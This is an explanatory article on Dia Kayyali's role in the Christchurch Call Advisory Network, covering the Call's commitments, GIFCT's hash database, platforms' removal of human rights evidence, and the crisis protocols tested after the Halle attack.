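# Dia Kayyali and the Christchurch Call Advisory Network

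## The Christchurch Call, its Advisory Network and Kayyali's roles

The Christchurch Call is a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand and France launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a group of civil society organisations, academics and technical experts, advises the signatories on carrying out the commitments. Dia Kayyali, a Syrian-American digital rights advocate who uses they/them pronouns, was a founding co-chair of the network and later sat on its core committee.

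### The attack and the text of the Call

On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist shot and killed 51 people at Friday prayers and wounded 40 others. He wore a body camera and broadcast the first 17 minutes, at the Al Noor mosque, on Facebook Live. The stream was online for nearly an hour before New Zealand police alerted Facebook to it, according to *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021). It drew about 4,000 views before the company took it down. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload, but re-edited versions were still appearing on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube more than a month later.

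Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the summit that adopted the Call. Their governments had drafted the text in about six weeks. They consulted the major US platforms while drafting it, according to *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023), a statement by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech.

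The Christchurch Call contains 25 commitments, the number given in Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, the May 2024 announcement that moved the Call's work to a new foundation. Governments make five commitments, including to address the causes of extremism through education and the fight against inequality, to enforce their existing laws, and to encourage media outlets to report on attacks without amplifying them. Companies make seven, including to prevent the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, to act on the risks specific to livestreaming, to let users appeal against removals, to publish regular figures, and to review whether their algorithms push people towards such material. In the other thirteen, governments and companies promise to work together, including on research, help for smaller platforms and a rapid joint response after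 an attack.

The Call is not binding. Its text sets no penalty for signatories that break their promises and no procedure for deciding whether they have. Some of the promises are also weakly worded. For example, governments agree only to "consider appropriate action" to prevent the misuse of online services. The text repeatedly requires action to be consistent with human rights and a free, open and secure internet, but it does not define terrorist and violent extremist content, so each government and company applies its own understanding of the term.

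### GIFCT and the shared database

Several of the companies' promises rely on an existing industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in July 2017 to coordinate their work against terrorist use of their platforms. Its best-known tool is a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints. Software makes a hash by converting an image or video into a numerical code from which the original is hard to reconstruct. When one member adds the hash of a terrorist video, the others can check their own services for copies. Each company decides what to do about a match under its own policies and terms of service, according to GIFCT's latest annual report (2026).

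The method has two limits that matter for the later disputes. Editing a video can change its fingerprint, and Bromell notes that the re-edited Christchurch footage had altered digital identifiers. A match also shows only that two files correspond, not whether the person posting the file supports the attacker, is a journalist or is collecting evidence.

GIFCT's members disagreed about what counts as terrorism, so they restricted the database to content related to organisations on a United Nations sanctions list and to a few declared incidents, including Christchurch. Even with these limits, 72% of the content in July 2020 was classed as "glorification of terrorist acts", a category that depends a good deal on how a reviewer interprets the material. The database held more than 300,000 hashes by early 2021.

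In September 2019, in response to the attack and the Call, GIFCT agreed to become an independent organisation with its own executive director. Companies kept control of the operating board, which appoints the director. An Independent Advisory Committee includes outsiders and has a seat for New Zealand, according to the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT). GIFCT had 39 member companies by November 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025).

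### The Paris meeting of May 2019

Civil society had only informal ways of influencing the draft. Jordan Carter, then chief executive of the New Zealand internet organisation InternetNZ, joined an advisory group that Ardern's team assembled in early April. In *Reporting back*, Carter recalled that he commented on drafts and that InternetNZ passed on the gist of concerns raised in an online forum it had set up. WITNESS (2019), a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, also gave feedback before the summit. But there was no public consultation, and Access Now (2019), an international digital rights group, complained that the two governments had worked out the recommendations "behind closed doors".

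On 14 May, the day before the launch, New Zealand brought about forty people from research, civil liberties, civil rights and anti-terrorism organisations to a meeting in Paris called Voices for Action. Participants had received the text two working days earlier, and according to Access Now, the organisers wanted their views on how to implement the Call, not on its substance. Companies and governments met separately. The hosts admitted two civil society observers to the summit, Carter for New Zealand and Salwa Toko of the French Digital Council for France, on the condition that they did not speak.

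Carter found that uncomfortable, since he could not raise any of the previous day's concerns with the leaders himself. But he credited Ardern with raising some of them, and accepted that the pace had left little room for a fuller process. His is a sympathetic insider's account, and he disclosed that the New Zealand government had paid for his accommodation and half his travel. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, had less reason to be generous but still called Ardern's several hours of direct discussion "rather unprecedented". It also noted that the invitation had come late and that the meeting fell during Ramadan, an awkward choice for a response to an attack on Muslims.

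The two groups had mixed views of the Call's substance. EFF welcomed the commitments on education, inequality and company transparency. Access Now thought the Call more measured than a proposed European regulation on terrorist content or a new Australian law that threatened social media executives, because the Call treated human rights both as an aim and as a limit on what governments could do. Both groups objected to the breadth of the phrase "online service providers", which could extend beyond social media to the companies that run the internet's basic infrastructure. The concern had a precedent in New Zealand, where internet providers had blocked access to whole sites after the attack.

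They objected more sharply to upload filters, software that checks files before they appear online and can block them. EFF reported that numerous groups at the Paris meeting considered such filters inherently inconsistent with fundamental freedoms. Access Now argued somewhat more narrowly that most decisions about violent content need a person to judge the context, and that companies should use automated systems only in a limited set of cases. Both groups thought the missing definition made the problem worse. EFF named Jordan and Spain as signatories that had used anti-terror measures to silence speech, while Access Now cited Jordan's prosecution of journalists under its terrorism law.

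InternetNZ also coordinated a joint civil society statement, which further argued against filters because they can prevent people from collecting evidence of human rights abuses. Kayyali brought similar professional concerns to the network a few months later.

### What the Advisory Network is for

New Zealand's government announced the Advisory Network in September 2019. Its members first met the Call's signatories that month in New York, during the UN General Assembly. On 23 September, three members addressed a meeting attended by more than a dozen heads of state and the leaders of technology companies: Deborah Brown of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Anjum Rahman of the Islamic Women's Council of New Zealand, and Kayyali, then at WITNESS. Civil society's two representatives at the leaders' table four months earlier had not been allowed to speak.

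Some organisations joined by invitation. The New Zealand government invited ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with technology and peacebuilding (ICT4Peace, 2019), while the Centre for Internet & Society in India applied and was accepted. The Centre published an early membership list of 42 organisations and two individuals. It includes EFF, Access Now, Reporters Without Borders, the Committee to Protect Journalists, Muslim community groups from New Zealand, universities, the Tony Blair Institute and Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist content. These members did not start with a shared view of how much content platforms should remove, so a statement from the network is poor evidence of what any single member, including Kayyali, thinks.

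The network's stated job is to give expert advice on carrying out the Call in a way consistent with human rights law and a free, open and secure internet. Lakhani (2025), in *Dr Suraj Lakhani appointed to the Christchurch Call Advisory Network*, says the mandate includes both the right to free expression and the right to be free from incitement to violence. The mandate comes from the Call, in which the signatories recognise that civil society can offer advice, work to increase transparency and help users with complaints and appeals.

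This kind of recognition gives the network no vote or veto, and signatories do not have to ask for its advice or follow it. Three years later, the network's co-chairs, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, wrote in *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022* that civil society had sat on an equal footing with governments and companies at that year's summit. But they also called for a part in decision-making and urged signatories to consult the network, which suggests that it did not yet have a right to either. Individual members could have some influence in other ways. Rahman, for example, was also vice-chair of GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee.

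The group of signatories that the network was supposed to advise kept growing. The French Embassy in Brunei's *The Christchurch Call to Action* lists seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies as adopting the Call in May 2019, counting Google and YouTube separately. Another 31 countries, UNESCO and the Council of Europe joined that September. The United States stayed out in 2019, citing possible conflicts with its constitutional protection of speech, but joined in May 2021 under President Biden. MFAT's *Case Study* counts 55 governments, the European Commission, two international organisations and ten companies by the second anniversary summit that month. MFAT's *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call* later announced two more companies, which made twelve. In November 2023, Witton (2023) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Discord and Vimeo had joined, along with 11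 new members of the Advisory Network. The network was still appointing members in 2025, when Lakhani, a criminologist at the University of Sussex, announced that he had joined.

### Kayyali's background and dates of office

Civil society had challenged the Call over state power over speech and the loss of evidence, and Kayyali has worked on both. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Dia Kayali*, a biography from Kayyali's time at WITNESS, traces their interest in surveillance to living as a Syrian-American in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kayyali has a law degree and worked as an activist at EFF on surveillance, anonymity, digital security and free expression. At WITNESS they managed the technology and advocacy programme, dealing with technology companies and working on tools that help people record abuses safely.

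They then became associate director for advocacy at Mnemonic, the parent organisation of the Syrian Archive and similar projects for Yemen and Sudan. Mnemonic preserves online documentation of human rights abuses, which may include videos that platforms delete as terrorist content. Kayyali worked there on the practical effects of content moderation decisions by lawmakers and companies.

EFF, WITNESS and the Syrian Archive were themselves early members of the Advisory Network. By September 2019 the three had written a joint paper on how rules against extremist speech affect human rights content. Kayyali's views on this subject were plainly close to those of their employers, but each organisation's papers and statements are its own.

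The exact start and end dates of Kayyali's term as co-chair are not public. The earliest dated record of the term is The Conversationalist's biography *Dia Kayyali* (12 February 2021), which also places them at Mnemonic by then. They were still co-chair around the Call's second anniversary in May 2021, when Patja, Douek and colleagues (2021) presented a Lawfare podcast interview with them. The term was over by mid-2022. In *Dia Dia*, a speaker biography for that year's conference, re:publica's organisers wrote that Kayyali had "served as co-chair" for two years. If that means exactly two years, the term probably began between September 2019 and the middle of 2020, and ended between September 2021 and the middle of 2022.

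Some web pages still give Kayyali's old title of co-chair as current, including Lawfare's *Dia Kayyali*, Tech Policy Press' *Dia Kayyali* and the Eradicate Hate Global Summit's *Dia Kayyali*, a speaker page for a 2022 event. The summit page matches the February 2021 biography almost word for word, so the organisers probably reused an old text, and in September 2022 Badii, Rahman and Vaughan signed as the current co-chairs, Vaughan on an interim basis. Kayyali had also left the Mnemonic post by November 2022, when Bread&Net's *Dia Kayyali* (2022), a biography for a digital rights conference, described both jobs as past.

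Kayyali either stayed in the network or had returned to it by 16 October 2024, when CPN-PREV, a Canadian member organisation working to prevent violent extremism, described them as "a founding co-chair" and "current core committee member". The description appears in *Christchurch Call Advisory Network’s Public Statement Marking One Year of War* (2024), which presents the network's statement on Gaza and a separate personal one by Kayyali. No dated record of a role for them in 2025 or 2026 has surfaced, so October 2024 is the last point at which their position in the network is certain.

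## The 2019 speech to world leaders and the deletion of evidence

Kayyali's speech to the Leaders' Dialogue in New York on 23 September 2019 was only four paragraphs long, and most of them were critical. Kayyali spoke as a member of the Advisory Network, but their employer, WITNESS, published the text the next day as "our comments", so it gives WITNESS's position as well as Kayyali's own. The network's other two speakers made their own statements, so the speech does not commit the network as a whole.

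### The three speeches

Kayyali thanked New Zealand for including civil society in the Call but objected to the pace. They said that working so quickly takes money and time, which favours professional NGOs from English-speaking and European countries over the communities most affected by violent extremist content and its removal. The other two speakers shared this concern. In *Speech at Leaders' Dialogue on Christchurch Call*, Rahman asked governments, companies and civil society to involve people from Africa, the Middle East, Asia, the Pacific and Latin America. Deborah Brown, whose statement the Association for Progressive Communications published, told the leaders that civil society needed resources to contribute.

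Kayyali named the rights to life, free expression, safety and dignity, and asked the signatories to balance them without sacrificing one for another. Kayyali cited the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, white supremacist violence and Hindu extremism as cases where online speech had done harm offline. Rahman also wanted equal weight for all rights. She complained that the Call's text mentioned only freedom of speech, although it does refer to human rights in general. But she emphasised how hate affects its targets, including their access to work, health care, education and justice, and argued that identical rules for everyone would fail because marginalised communities have less power to respond. Kayyali spoke more about what is lost when content is removed. Neither speaker offered a rule that would help a moderator decide what to do with a particular video.

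Kayyali then accused platforms of unequal treatment, saying they had spent years and huge resources on content from the Arab and Muslim world but had expelled notorious white supremacists only in the past year. Kayyali gave no figures. Brown made much the same complaint and also named violent misogyny and anti-LGBTIQ extremism as neglected threats.

One likely cause of the imbalance is the lists that companies use. *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib et al., May 2019), a joint paper by EFF, Syrian Archive and WITNESS that Kayyali co-wrote, explains that US platforms rely on the State Department's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations because there is no agreed definition of a terrorist. US law does not require platforms to remove those groups' posts. Because a list of foreign groups does not cover American white supremacists, the imbalance could arise even if individual moderators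 are not prejudiced.

Kayyali ended with the causes of extremism, saying that removing content without fighting the injustice behind it was "a bandaid on a broken arm". The Call contains promises on education and inequality, so this was a criticism of what the signatories had done first. The day's main announcements support that criticism, since the Advisory Network, a crisis protocol and the reform of GIFCT all concerned the handling of content. Brown pointed to another cause, advertising-funded businesses whose algorithms favour extreme material. She was also more specific than Kayyali about oversight, asking companies to open their databases of affected content to independent audit and to offer remedies to users in every country and language.

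WITNESS's introduction to the speech contained harsher criticism of the signatories than the speech itself. WITNESS wrote that some of the governments were themselves encouraging or allowing violent extremist content, and that some had called political opponents or human rights defenders terrorists.

### How removal catches documentation

The most easily tested claim in the speech is that platforms' "black box" algorithms had deleted massive amounts of human rights content, including tens of thousands of videos like those that courts and inspectors had used.

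To build such an algorithm, a company collects examples of what it considers extremist, such as a large number of Islamic State videos, and trains software to flag similar uploads, which a moderator may then review. A witness's footage exposing an atrocity can look very much like the perpetrators' footage celebrating it. If a company wrongly judges a video to be extremist and adds its hash to GIFCT's database, other members can repeat the mistake. Al Jaloud and colleagues complained that no outsider had audited the companies' software and that human rights groups had no access to the database.

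Their first three examples come from Facebook. In 2017 the company removed a group called "Independence for Chechnya!" as a terrorist or criminal organisation, although its training manuals listed that Chechen independence movement as permitted. Facebook admitted the error. Kurdish activists alleged that the company repeatedly removed posts that broke no rule. Of the groups seeking an independent Kurdistan, governments treat only the Kurdistan Workers' Party as terrorist. Facebook's policy allowed users to criticise the party but not to praise it. Facebook also took down a prominent Emirati journalist's post, a picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah overlaid with a rainbow flag to mock his support among parts of the political left.

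These cases show that blunt rules lead to the removal of dissent and satire, but are weak evidence about algorithms. The paper attributes the removal of the Nasrallah picture to human moderators, who were told to remove most images of known terrorist leaders' faces.

The evidence from YouTube is more relevant to Kayyali's point. Syrian Archive counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that became unavailable there between 2011 and May 2019, 381 of which showed airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. The paper gives only individual examples for Yemen and Ukraine, including a video of the 2016 bombing of a hall in Sana'a and one of Russian military equipment in the Donbas.

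"Unavailable" is a broad term, however. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) includes larger counts from Syrian Archive and its Yemeni sister project, along with a check of the links in Human Rights Watch's own reports:

| Collection, checked April to June 2020 | Items | No longer available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
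| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |
| Human Rights Watch, links to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |

Some users had probably deleted their own posts or made them private, and the error messages seldom gave a reason. Mnemonic, the archives' parent organisation, was also campaigning on the issue. Human Rights Watch campaigns on it too, but it found a loss of similar size in a separate collection.

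The timing of the losses is better evidence that automation caused them. In *Privacy and Data Protection / Access*, a paper published by GIFCT (2022), Kayyali writes that in July 2017 Syrian groups noticed YouTube deleting videos and suspending accounts faster than ever. Google had announced less than a month earlier that it would use machine learning to detect such content. YouTube restored thousands of the videos over the next several years, which suggests it accepted that many of the removals were wrong.

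Human Rights Watch reports that Facebook removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda" in the first quarter of 2020 and restored about 222,000, equal to 3.5% of that quarter's removals. The true error rate may well be higher, since people in a war zone who have died, gone to prison or lost access to their email cannot easily appeal. The archives' counts also miss some losses. About half of the 6.1 million videos that YouTube removed for all reasons in that quarter came down before any user had seen them, so nobody outside the company could have saved a copy.

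Kayyali's figure of "tens of thousands" is therefore plausible, and small compared with the archives' totals. But only the companies could confirm how many of the missing videos they themselves had removed, and how many of those removals software had initiated.

### Video in court

Kayyali gave the leaders two examples of what such videos can do, a Libyan arrest warrant and an investigation by chemical weapons inspectors.

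The International Criminal Court issued its first warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in an armed group in eastern Libya, in August 2017 and a second in July 2018. It accused him of murder as a war crime over the killing of 33 people. According to Human Rights Watch, the warrants were based largely on seven videos of killings on social media, some of which al-Werfalli's own unit had posted. This was the first time such videos had played a key role in prompting the court to investigate a particular series of crimes. Investigators were following events as they happened and could save the footage. The court usually starts investigating years later, when a platform may have already removed the footage, and the court has no police powers to demand a copy.

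The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons used online video in a similar way. Kayyali cited footage of a 2014 barrel bombing in Syria, but an example from after the speech is better documented. In April 2020, the organisation's team for identifying who carried out chemical attacks attributed a March 2017 attack to orders from the highest level of Syria's armed forces. Its evidence included online videos. By then, Syrian Archive had built a database of 212 suspected chemical attacks from 861 videos, mostly from YouTube.

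National courts have used the material more often. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten convictions in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in cases involving photos or videos from social media. In a Swedish trial over the killing of seven captured Syrian soldiers, posts on Facebook and Twitter helped establish that only 41 hours had passed between capture and execution, as Al Jaloud and colleagues note.

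The videos matter, but the harm from deleting them is harder to establish. In most documented cases, evidence was delayed or nearly lost. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public online material, had to search for copies of deleted posts when lawyers asked for its evidence on the downing of Flight MH17. One of its investigators found an unusually clear video of an airstrike in Yemen, but it disappeared from YouTube the next day. He learned in 2020 that Mnemonic had a copy. Platform removal is only one of several obstacles to using such evidence. Peake's *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* also lists poor internet access, the difficulty of finding relevant posts, disinformation and the fear of AI-manipulated media.

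### The case for fast removal

Victims also have good reasons to want violent content removed quickly, since every copy left online can reach their families. The Association for Progressive Communications blamed the copying of the Christchurch video for a rapid spread of "fear and suffering". A paper on human rights during attacks, in a collection from GIFCT (2022), lists victims of both terrorism and counter-terrorism among the people whose rights are at stake.

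Myanmar shows the harm that can result when platforms remove content too slowly. From August 2017 the security forces used Facebook to dehumanise the Rohingya and incite violence, during a campaign that drove more than 740,000 people into Bangladesh. Facebook did not remove most of the military's pages and accounts until a year later. An expert on the country told Human Rights Watch that the company probably had too few moderators who spoke Burmese. Although Human Rights Watch is concerned about lost evidence, it concludes that companies are right to promptly remove anything that could incite violence.

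But the same Facebook posts later became important evidence of genocidal intent in Gambia's case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, so the Rohingya needed Facebook to keep copies of the posts even after taking them down.

A company can hide a post from the public without destroying it. US law already requires this for child sexual exploitation material. Companies must take it down, preserve it for 90 days and send a copy to a national centre that may keep it indefinitely. Human Rights Watch recommends learning from that system. Atrocity footage would be harder to handle, since someone would first have to decide what counts as potential evidence.

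### What Kayyali's 2022 paper proposes

In 2020, while still at WITNESS, Kayyali warned in Human Rights Watch's report that GIFCT might bring in human rights experts "as window-dressing" while governments and companies worked closely together. Kayyali, by then employed by Mnemonic, nevertheless led the 2022 paper for GIFCT's Legal Frameworks Working Group. GIFCT funds the people or organisations that lead such projects. The paper's recommendations are in the working group's name, so they are not simply Kayyali's or Mnemonic's.

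Kayyali is more cautious in the GIFCT paper than the 2019 speech might suggest, writing that it would be a mistake to ask platforms to keep everything, or to hand it to most non-governmental groups. Most people who appear in the footage are not suspects, and many are vulnerable. Governments can misuse stored posts. Egypt's police, for example, pursued LGBTQ people after pictures of concertgoers with a rainbow flag circulated in 2017. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime. When a platform takes a post down but keeps a copy, users can also no longer change its privacy settings.

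The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, bars platforms from giving the contents of users' communications to third parties, with exceptions for law enforcement and certain foreign governments. The International Criminal Court and UN investigators do not fit easily into either exception. Another US statute lets federal courts order the disclosure of evidence for international tribunals, but social media companies cite the 1986 act as a reason not to share it, according to a 2022 article in Just Security, a law and policy journal.

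Facebook did so in August 2020, when Gambia asked a US court for the Myanmar officials' deleted posts. Later that month, Facebook announced that it had lawfully given UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018, so the act did not prevent all cooperation. Kayyali doubts that the act covers public posts at all and thinks companies' fear of liability is a large part of the problem.

The other law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, requires companies to hold personal data only for stated purposes and limited periods, and gives people a right to have it erased. Law enforcement is exempt, and the regulation had not impeded war crimes prosecutions in Swedish and German courts that used online material. It was unclear whether it would restrict transfers to the International Criminal Court or the UN.

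The working group's main proposal is a very narrow exception to the US act that would let the court and UN investigative bodies obtain content relevant to genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and a few similar violations. The paper suggests they might have to apply to a US magistrate judge and meet standards close to those for a search warrant, including probable cause and a precise description of what they want. Platforms would also tell users that their data could be used to prosecute these violations, and publish how long they keep removed content.

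The proposal would give archives such as Mnemonic no new access, since the paper leaves civil society's needs to further research. Permission to disclose a video is also useless if the company has already destroyed it. Kayyali surveyed companies on how long they kept data, and only one replied.

The paper's Yemen and Ukraine cases suggest how much politics affects which evidence survives. In October and November 2020, investigators lost an important source when 53,846 tweets in Mnemonic's Yemeni collection became unavailable, compared with the usual few thousand a month. The Trump administration had indicated that it would designate the Houthis, the armed movement that controls northern Yemen, as a terrorist organisation. Twitter said it removed the tweets for breaking its rules on spam and manipulation. Kayyali reasonably calls the timing suspicious, but timing alone does not disprove Twitter's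 explanation.

Mnemonic and Bellingcat saw platforms remove less content from the war in Ukraine than from the war in Syria. Kayyali says this was because few of the combatants in Ukraine belonged to designated terrorist groups, the posts were not in Arabic, and Ukraine had wide public and government support. The paper gives no removal rates for the two wars, so the comparison rests on informed observation, but it fits the 2019 complaint about unequal treatment. The war in Ukraine also exposed new weak points, as investigators relied heavily on TikTok and Telegram and reported that whole Telegram channels disappeared without warning.

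### What has come of the proposals

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has moved furthest on preservation. The Oversight Board (2022), which reviews the company's content decisions, urged it to prioritise an earlier recommendation for a policy on collecting, preserving and sharing possible evidence of violations of international law. In 2023 the board asked again, for a protocol on atrocity crimes. According to Just Security, WITNESS, Mnemonic, Human Rights Watch and others had long called for platforms to preserve such evidence, so the change cannot be credited to Kayyali's paper alone.

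In *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), Meta agreed to define a consistent approach to retaining potential evidence but promised the Oversight Board only a confidential briefing on the details. It was less forthcoming about new ways to disclose the material, citing "myriad legal, regulatory, and privacy challenges". Turner's *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* (2024) announced that the retention approach was complete.

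Progress on wrongful removals has been slower. The Board asked Meta for a system to detect when its list of banned symbols causes a spike in removals of harmless posts, a problem much like the one with the Nasrallah picture. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated in June 2026, lists the company as still assessing whether this is feasible. Meta has partly accepted another request, to study how its ban on relaying official communications from designated groups affects civilians in armed conflicts.

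Access for international investigators has made the least progress. No record has surfaced of Congress adopting the proposed exception. In March 2022, Oxford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the International Bar Association began a project on whether international investigators could gain the power to compel platforms directly. The Blavatnik School of Government's web page for the project, *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*, gives no end date and describes the final report as still to come.

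The working group's exception, which would require the United States to open its companies' records to the International Criminal Court, has also become politically harder to adopt. In September 2025 the US government sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups for helping the court, Common Dreams reported. YouTube then deleted the groups' accounts, including more than 700 videos by the count in TRT World's *YouTube takes down hundreds of Palestinian rights videos after US sanctions*.

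## Crisis protocols and government pressure on platforms

In New York, the Call's leaders announced a crisis protocol for governments and companies to alert each other and act when footage of an attack spreads online. Wrongful removals are more likely in an emergency because companies have to judge content quickly and with incomplete information, sometimes under government pressure.

### Three linked protocols

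The Christchurch attack led to three voluntary international protocols, run by the Call, GIFCT and the EU. Governments and companies developed the Call's version in discussions that included some civil society groups, according to Scoop's *Shared Crisis Response Protocol*, and GIFCT built its Content Incident Protocol from it. The legal news service IRIS Merlin reported that the EU's protocol was meant to contribute to the same effort.

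New Zealand's government later led a comparison of the protocols, which appears in *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (Saltman, 2022). That comparison and the European Commission's *EUIF Factsheet May 2023* (2023) describe how each one worked at the time:

| Protocol | Who can start a response | What content qualifies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch Call | Signatory governments | Content linked to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack | Governments and companies share information and coordinate |
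| GIFCT | GIFCT | Footage of terrorism or mass violence made by an attacker or accomplice | GIFCT alerts its members, which share hashes and act under their own rules |
| European Union | A member state, Europol or an affected company raises the alert | Content linked to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack | Europol, governments and companies share information and coordinate |

GIFCT's protocol covered mass violence in general because an attacker's motive is often unclear in the first hours. It left out bystanders' footage, which the other protocols tended to consider case by case. Officials using the Call's or the EU's protocol also had to decide whether an event was a crisis, based on how fast the content was spreading and how many countries and companies it might affect.

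Governments cannot activate GIFCT's protocol themselves. According to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*, the formal decision belongs to its Operating Board, which the member companies control. GIFCT then informs the governments concerned. For most governments outside the EU, the Call's protocol was the only way to start a collective response.

### The Halle attack, stage by stage

On 9 October 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people. GIFCT responded by activating its new protocol for the first time. Another paper in Saltman's collection follows the attack through eight stages and examines whose rights each stage affects. Its lead author, Farzaneh Badii, was a co-chair of the Advisory Network by September 2022, but she wrote the paper for GIFCT's working group on crisis response, not for the network.

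The first stage, the "horizon", is the period just before an attack. Police, platforms and the organisations running the protocols have to decide whether to monitor people who might be planning one. Monitoring can save lives, but it intrudes on people's privacy and free expression. Nobody was monitoring the gunman at Halle, who posted a manifesto on Meguca, a site loosely connected to the message board 4chan, and streamed on Twitch for 35 minutes to about five viewers.

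In the next three stages, platforms and GIFCT identify the incident, usually from a tip, news coverage or their own monitoring, and check that it is real. About 2,200 people watched the recording of the Halle attack before someone reported it and Twitch took it down. The delay mattered mainly because the video could have incited further attacks.

GIFCT then had to assess whether the attack met its criteria, including a terrorist or violent extremist motive and footage that might go viral. Missing a real attack harms victims, while wrongly treating content as terrorist can restrict lawful speech or even contribute to a wrongful arrest. Halle was an easy case. The storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, for which nobody activated a protocol, was much harder because bystanders and sympathisers posted footage alongside the perpetrators and it was difficult to tell protest from violent extremism.

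At the sixth stage, GIFCT activated the protocol and notified its members, but Badii could not establish what level of action GIFCT had told them to take. This guidance affects victims' chances of justice because companies may delete evidence unless asked to preserve it.

Each company then decided what to remove, what to keep and what to add to the hash database. The paper says these actions may have stopped the video from going viral, which would have protected people from further violence. It also warns that investigators who search public posts for an attacker's contacts can end up profiling innocent people.

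The EU activated its protocol for the murder of the French teacher Samuel Paty in October 2020, a case that shows why removing content quickly and preserving it both matter at this stage. The killer posted a picture of the body on Twitter, and many of Paty's pupils saw it. But the platforms deleted images so quickly that the police lost information about the killer and where he had gone.

In the final stage, GIFCT and its members decide when to end the response and what to change. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, they originally ended it once the volume of content had noticeably fallen, and then held a debrief. Their decisions can affect people with no connection to the attack, because the new hashes stay in use.

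For Halle, the paper records "no known violations" of most rights at most stages. This is weak reassurance, because even a working group inside GIFCT could not find out what the members had been asked to do.

### How one mistake reaches other platforms

A moderator at one company might mistake a journalist's report for propaganda because it contains a few seconds of an attacker's video, remove it and add its hash to GIFCT's database. A large platform that finds a match may ask a person to look at the report, but a small one may not have the staff to check and so may remove every match automatically. The journalist would then have to appeal to each company separately, perhaps without knowing that a shared hash caused the removals.

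In February 2020, eighteen civil society organisations warned about automatic removal by small companies in a letter reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Letter to New Executive Director, Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2020). The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, still raised the concern in *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which calls for ways to contest and correct shared signals. It adds that wrongful enforcement is more likely to affect Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages.

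A correct hash can cause a wrongful removal too. Some people shared the Christchurch video in good faith to raise awareness of the attack, and felt that treating their posts as extremist content violated their freedom of expression.

Giving up shared hashes would also do harm. One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that not using them probably posed greater human rights risks than using them, particularly for protecting children and preventing violence.

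### Speed and informal pressure

The main argument for the protocols is that a warning in the first hour is far more useful than one the next day, because platforms that receive hashes early can block copies of a video before it goes viral. No shared procedure existed when the Christchurch video spread.

The argument is sensible, but there is little evidence of how much the protocols reduce viral spread. The Halle video had a small audience before GIFCT acted, so it might never have gone viral anyway. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* gives Halle as an example of an attack that called for increased monitoring, one level below a crisis. The 2022 comparison found that the protocols had led to few coordinated takedowns, but had improved communication and strengthened relationships between governments, companies and others.

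In May 2019, the Internet Governance Project was worried about closer relationships between governments and platforms. It argued that a company moderating its own platform is at least somewhat accountable to users, who can leave, and that a democratic government censoring speech directly has to follow the law. But when governments pressure companies to restrict speech, it said, the result is "government action without the constraints of law".

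The February 2020 letter explains how this could happen. Companies' rules often prohibit more than the law does, and companies apply them worldwide. A government that wants a lawful post removed can point to those rules instead of going to court, and the post may then disappear everywhere.

The protocols are voluntary, but this only partly answers the objection, because the pressure works through decisions that are formally each company's own. Defenders have a better reply, which is that the protocols are narrow. Writing about the Call as a whole before the protocols existed, the Internet Governance Project, which left the Advisory Network in 2023, accepted that removing explicit videos of attacks might make sense and said that such videos can be identified with certainty only after the attack. GIFCT's original protocol dealt with almost exactly this kind of content. The objection becomes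 stronger as the protocols extend to other content.

Outsiders also have no good way to check the results, because the database does not contain the videos themselves. The 2020 letter therefore asked GIFCT or its members to keep a repository of the underlying material for independent review.

In 2022 GIFCT's working group recommended developing civil society's role in crisis response. It also asked everyone running a protocol to use Badii's framework to identify whose rights were at risk at each stage. Its main example of civil society's role was helping companies and governments find content, which would not give civil society a say in what they removed. In September 2022 the Advisory Network's co-chairs asked to take part in the Call's decision-making more generally. Badii was involved in both efforts, but governments and companies also took part in GIFCT's working groups, so the recommendations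 on crisis response are not the network's.

### Kayyali and the appeals of 2020

The February 2020 letter went to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. Its signatories refused to apply for seats on GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee. They said government members would have too much influence, and that some NGOs might depend on those governments for funding or fear reprisals from them. They wanted an independent, public assessment of GIFCT's effects on human rights.

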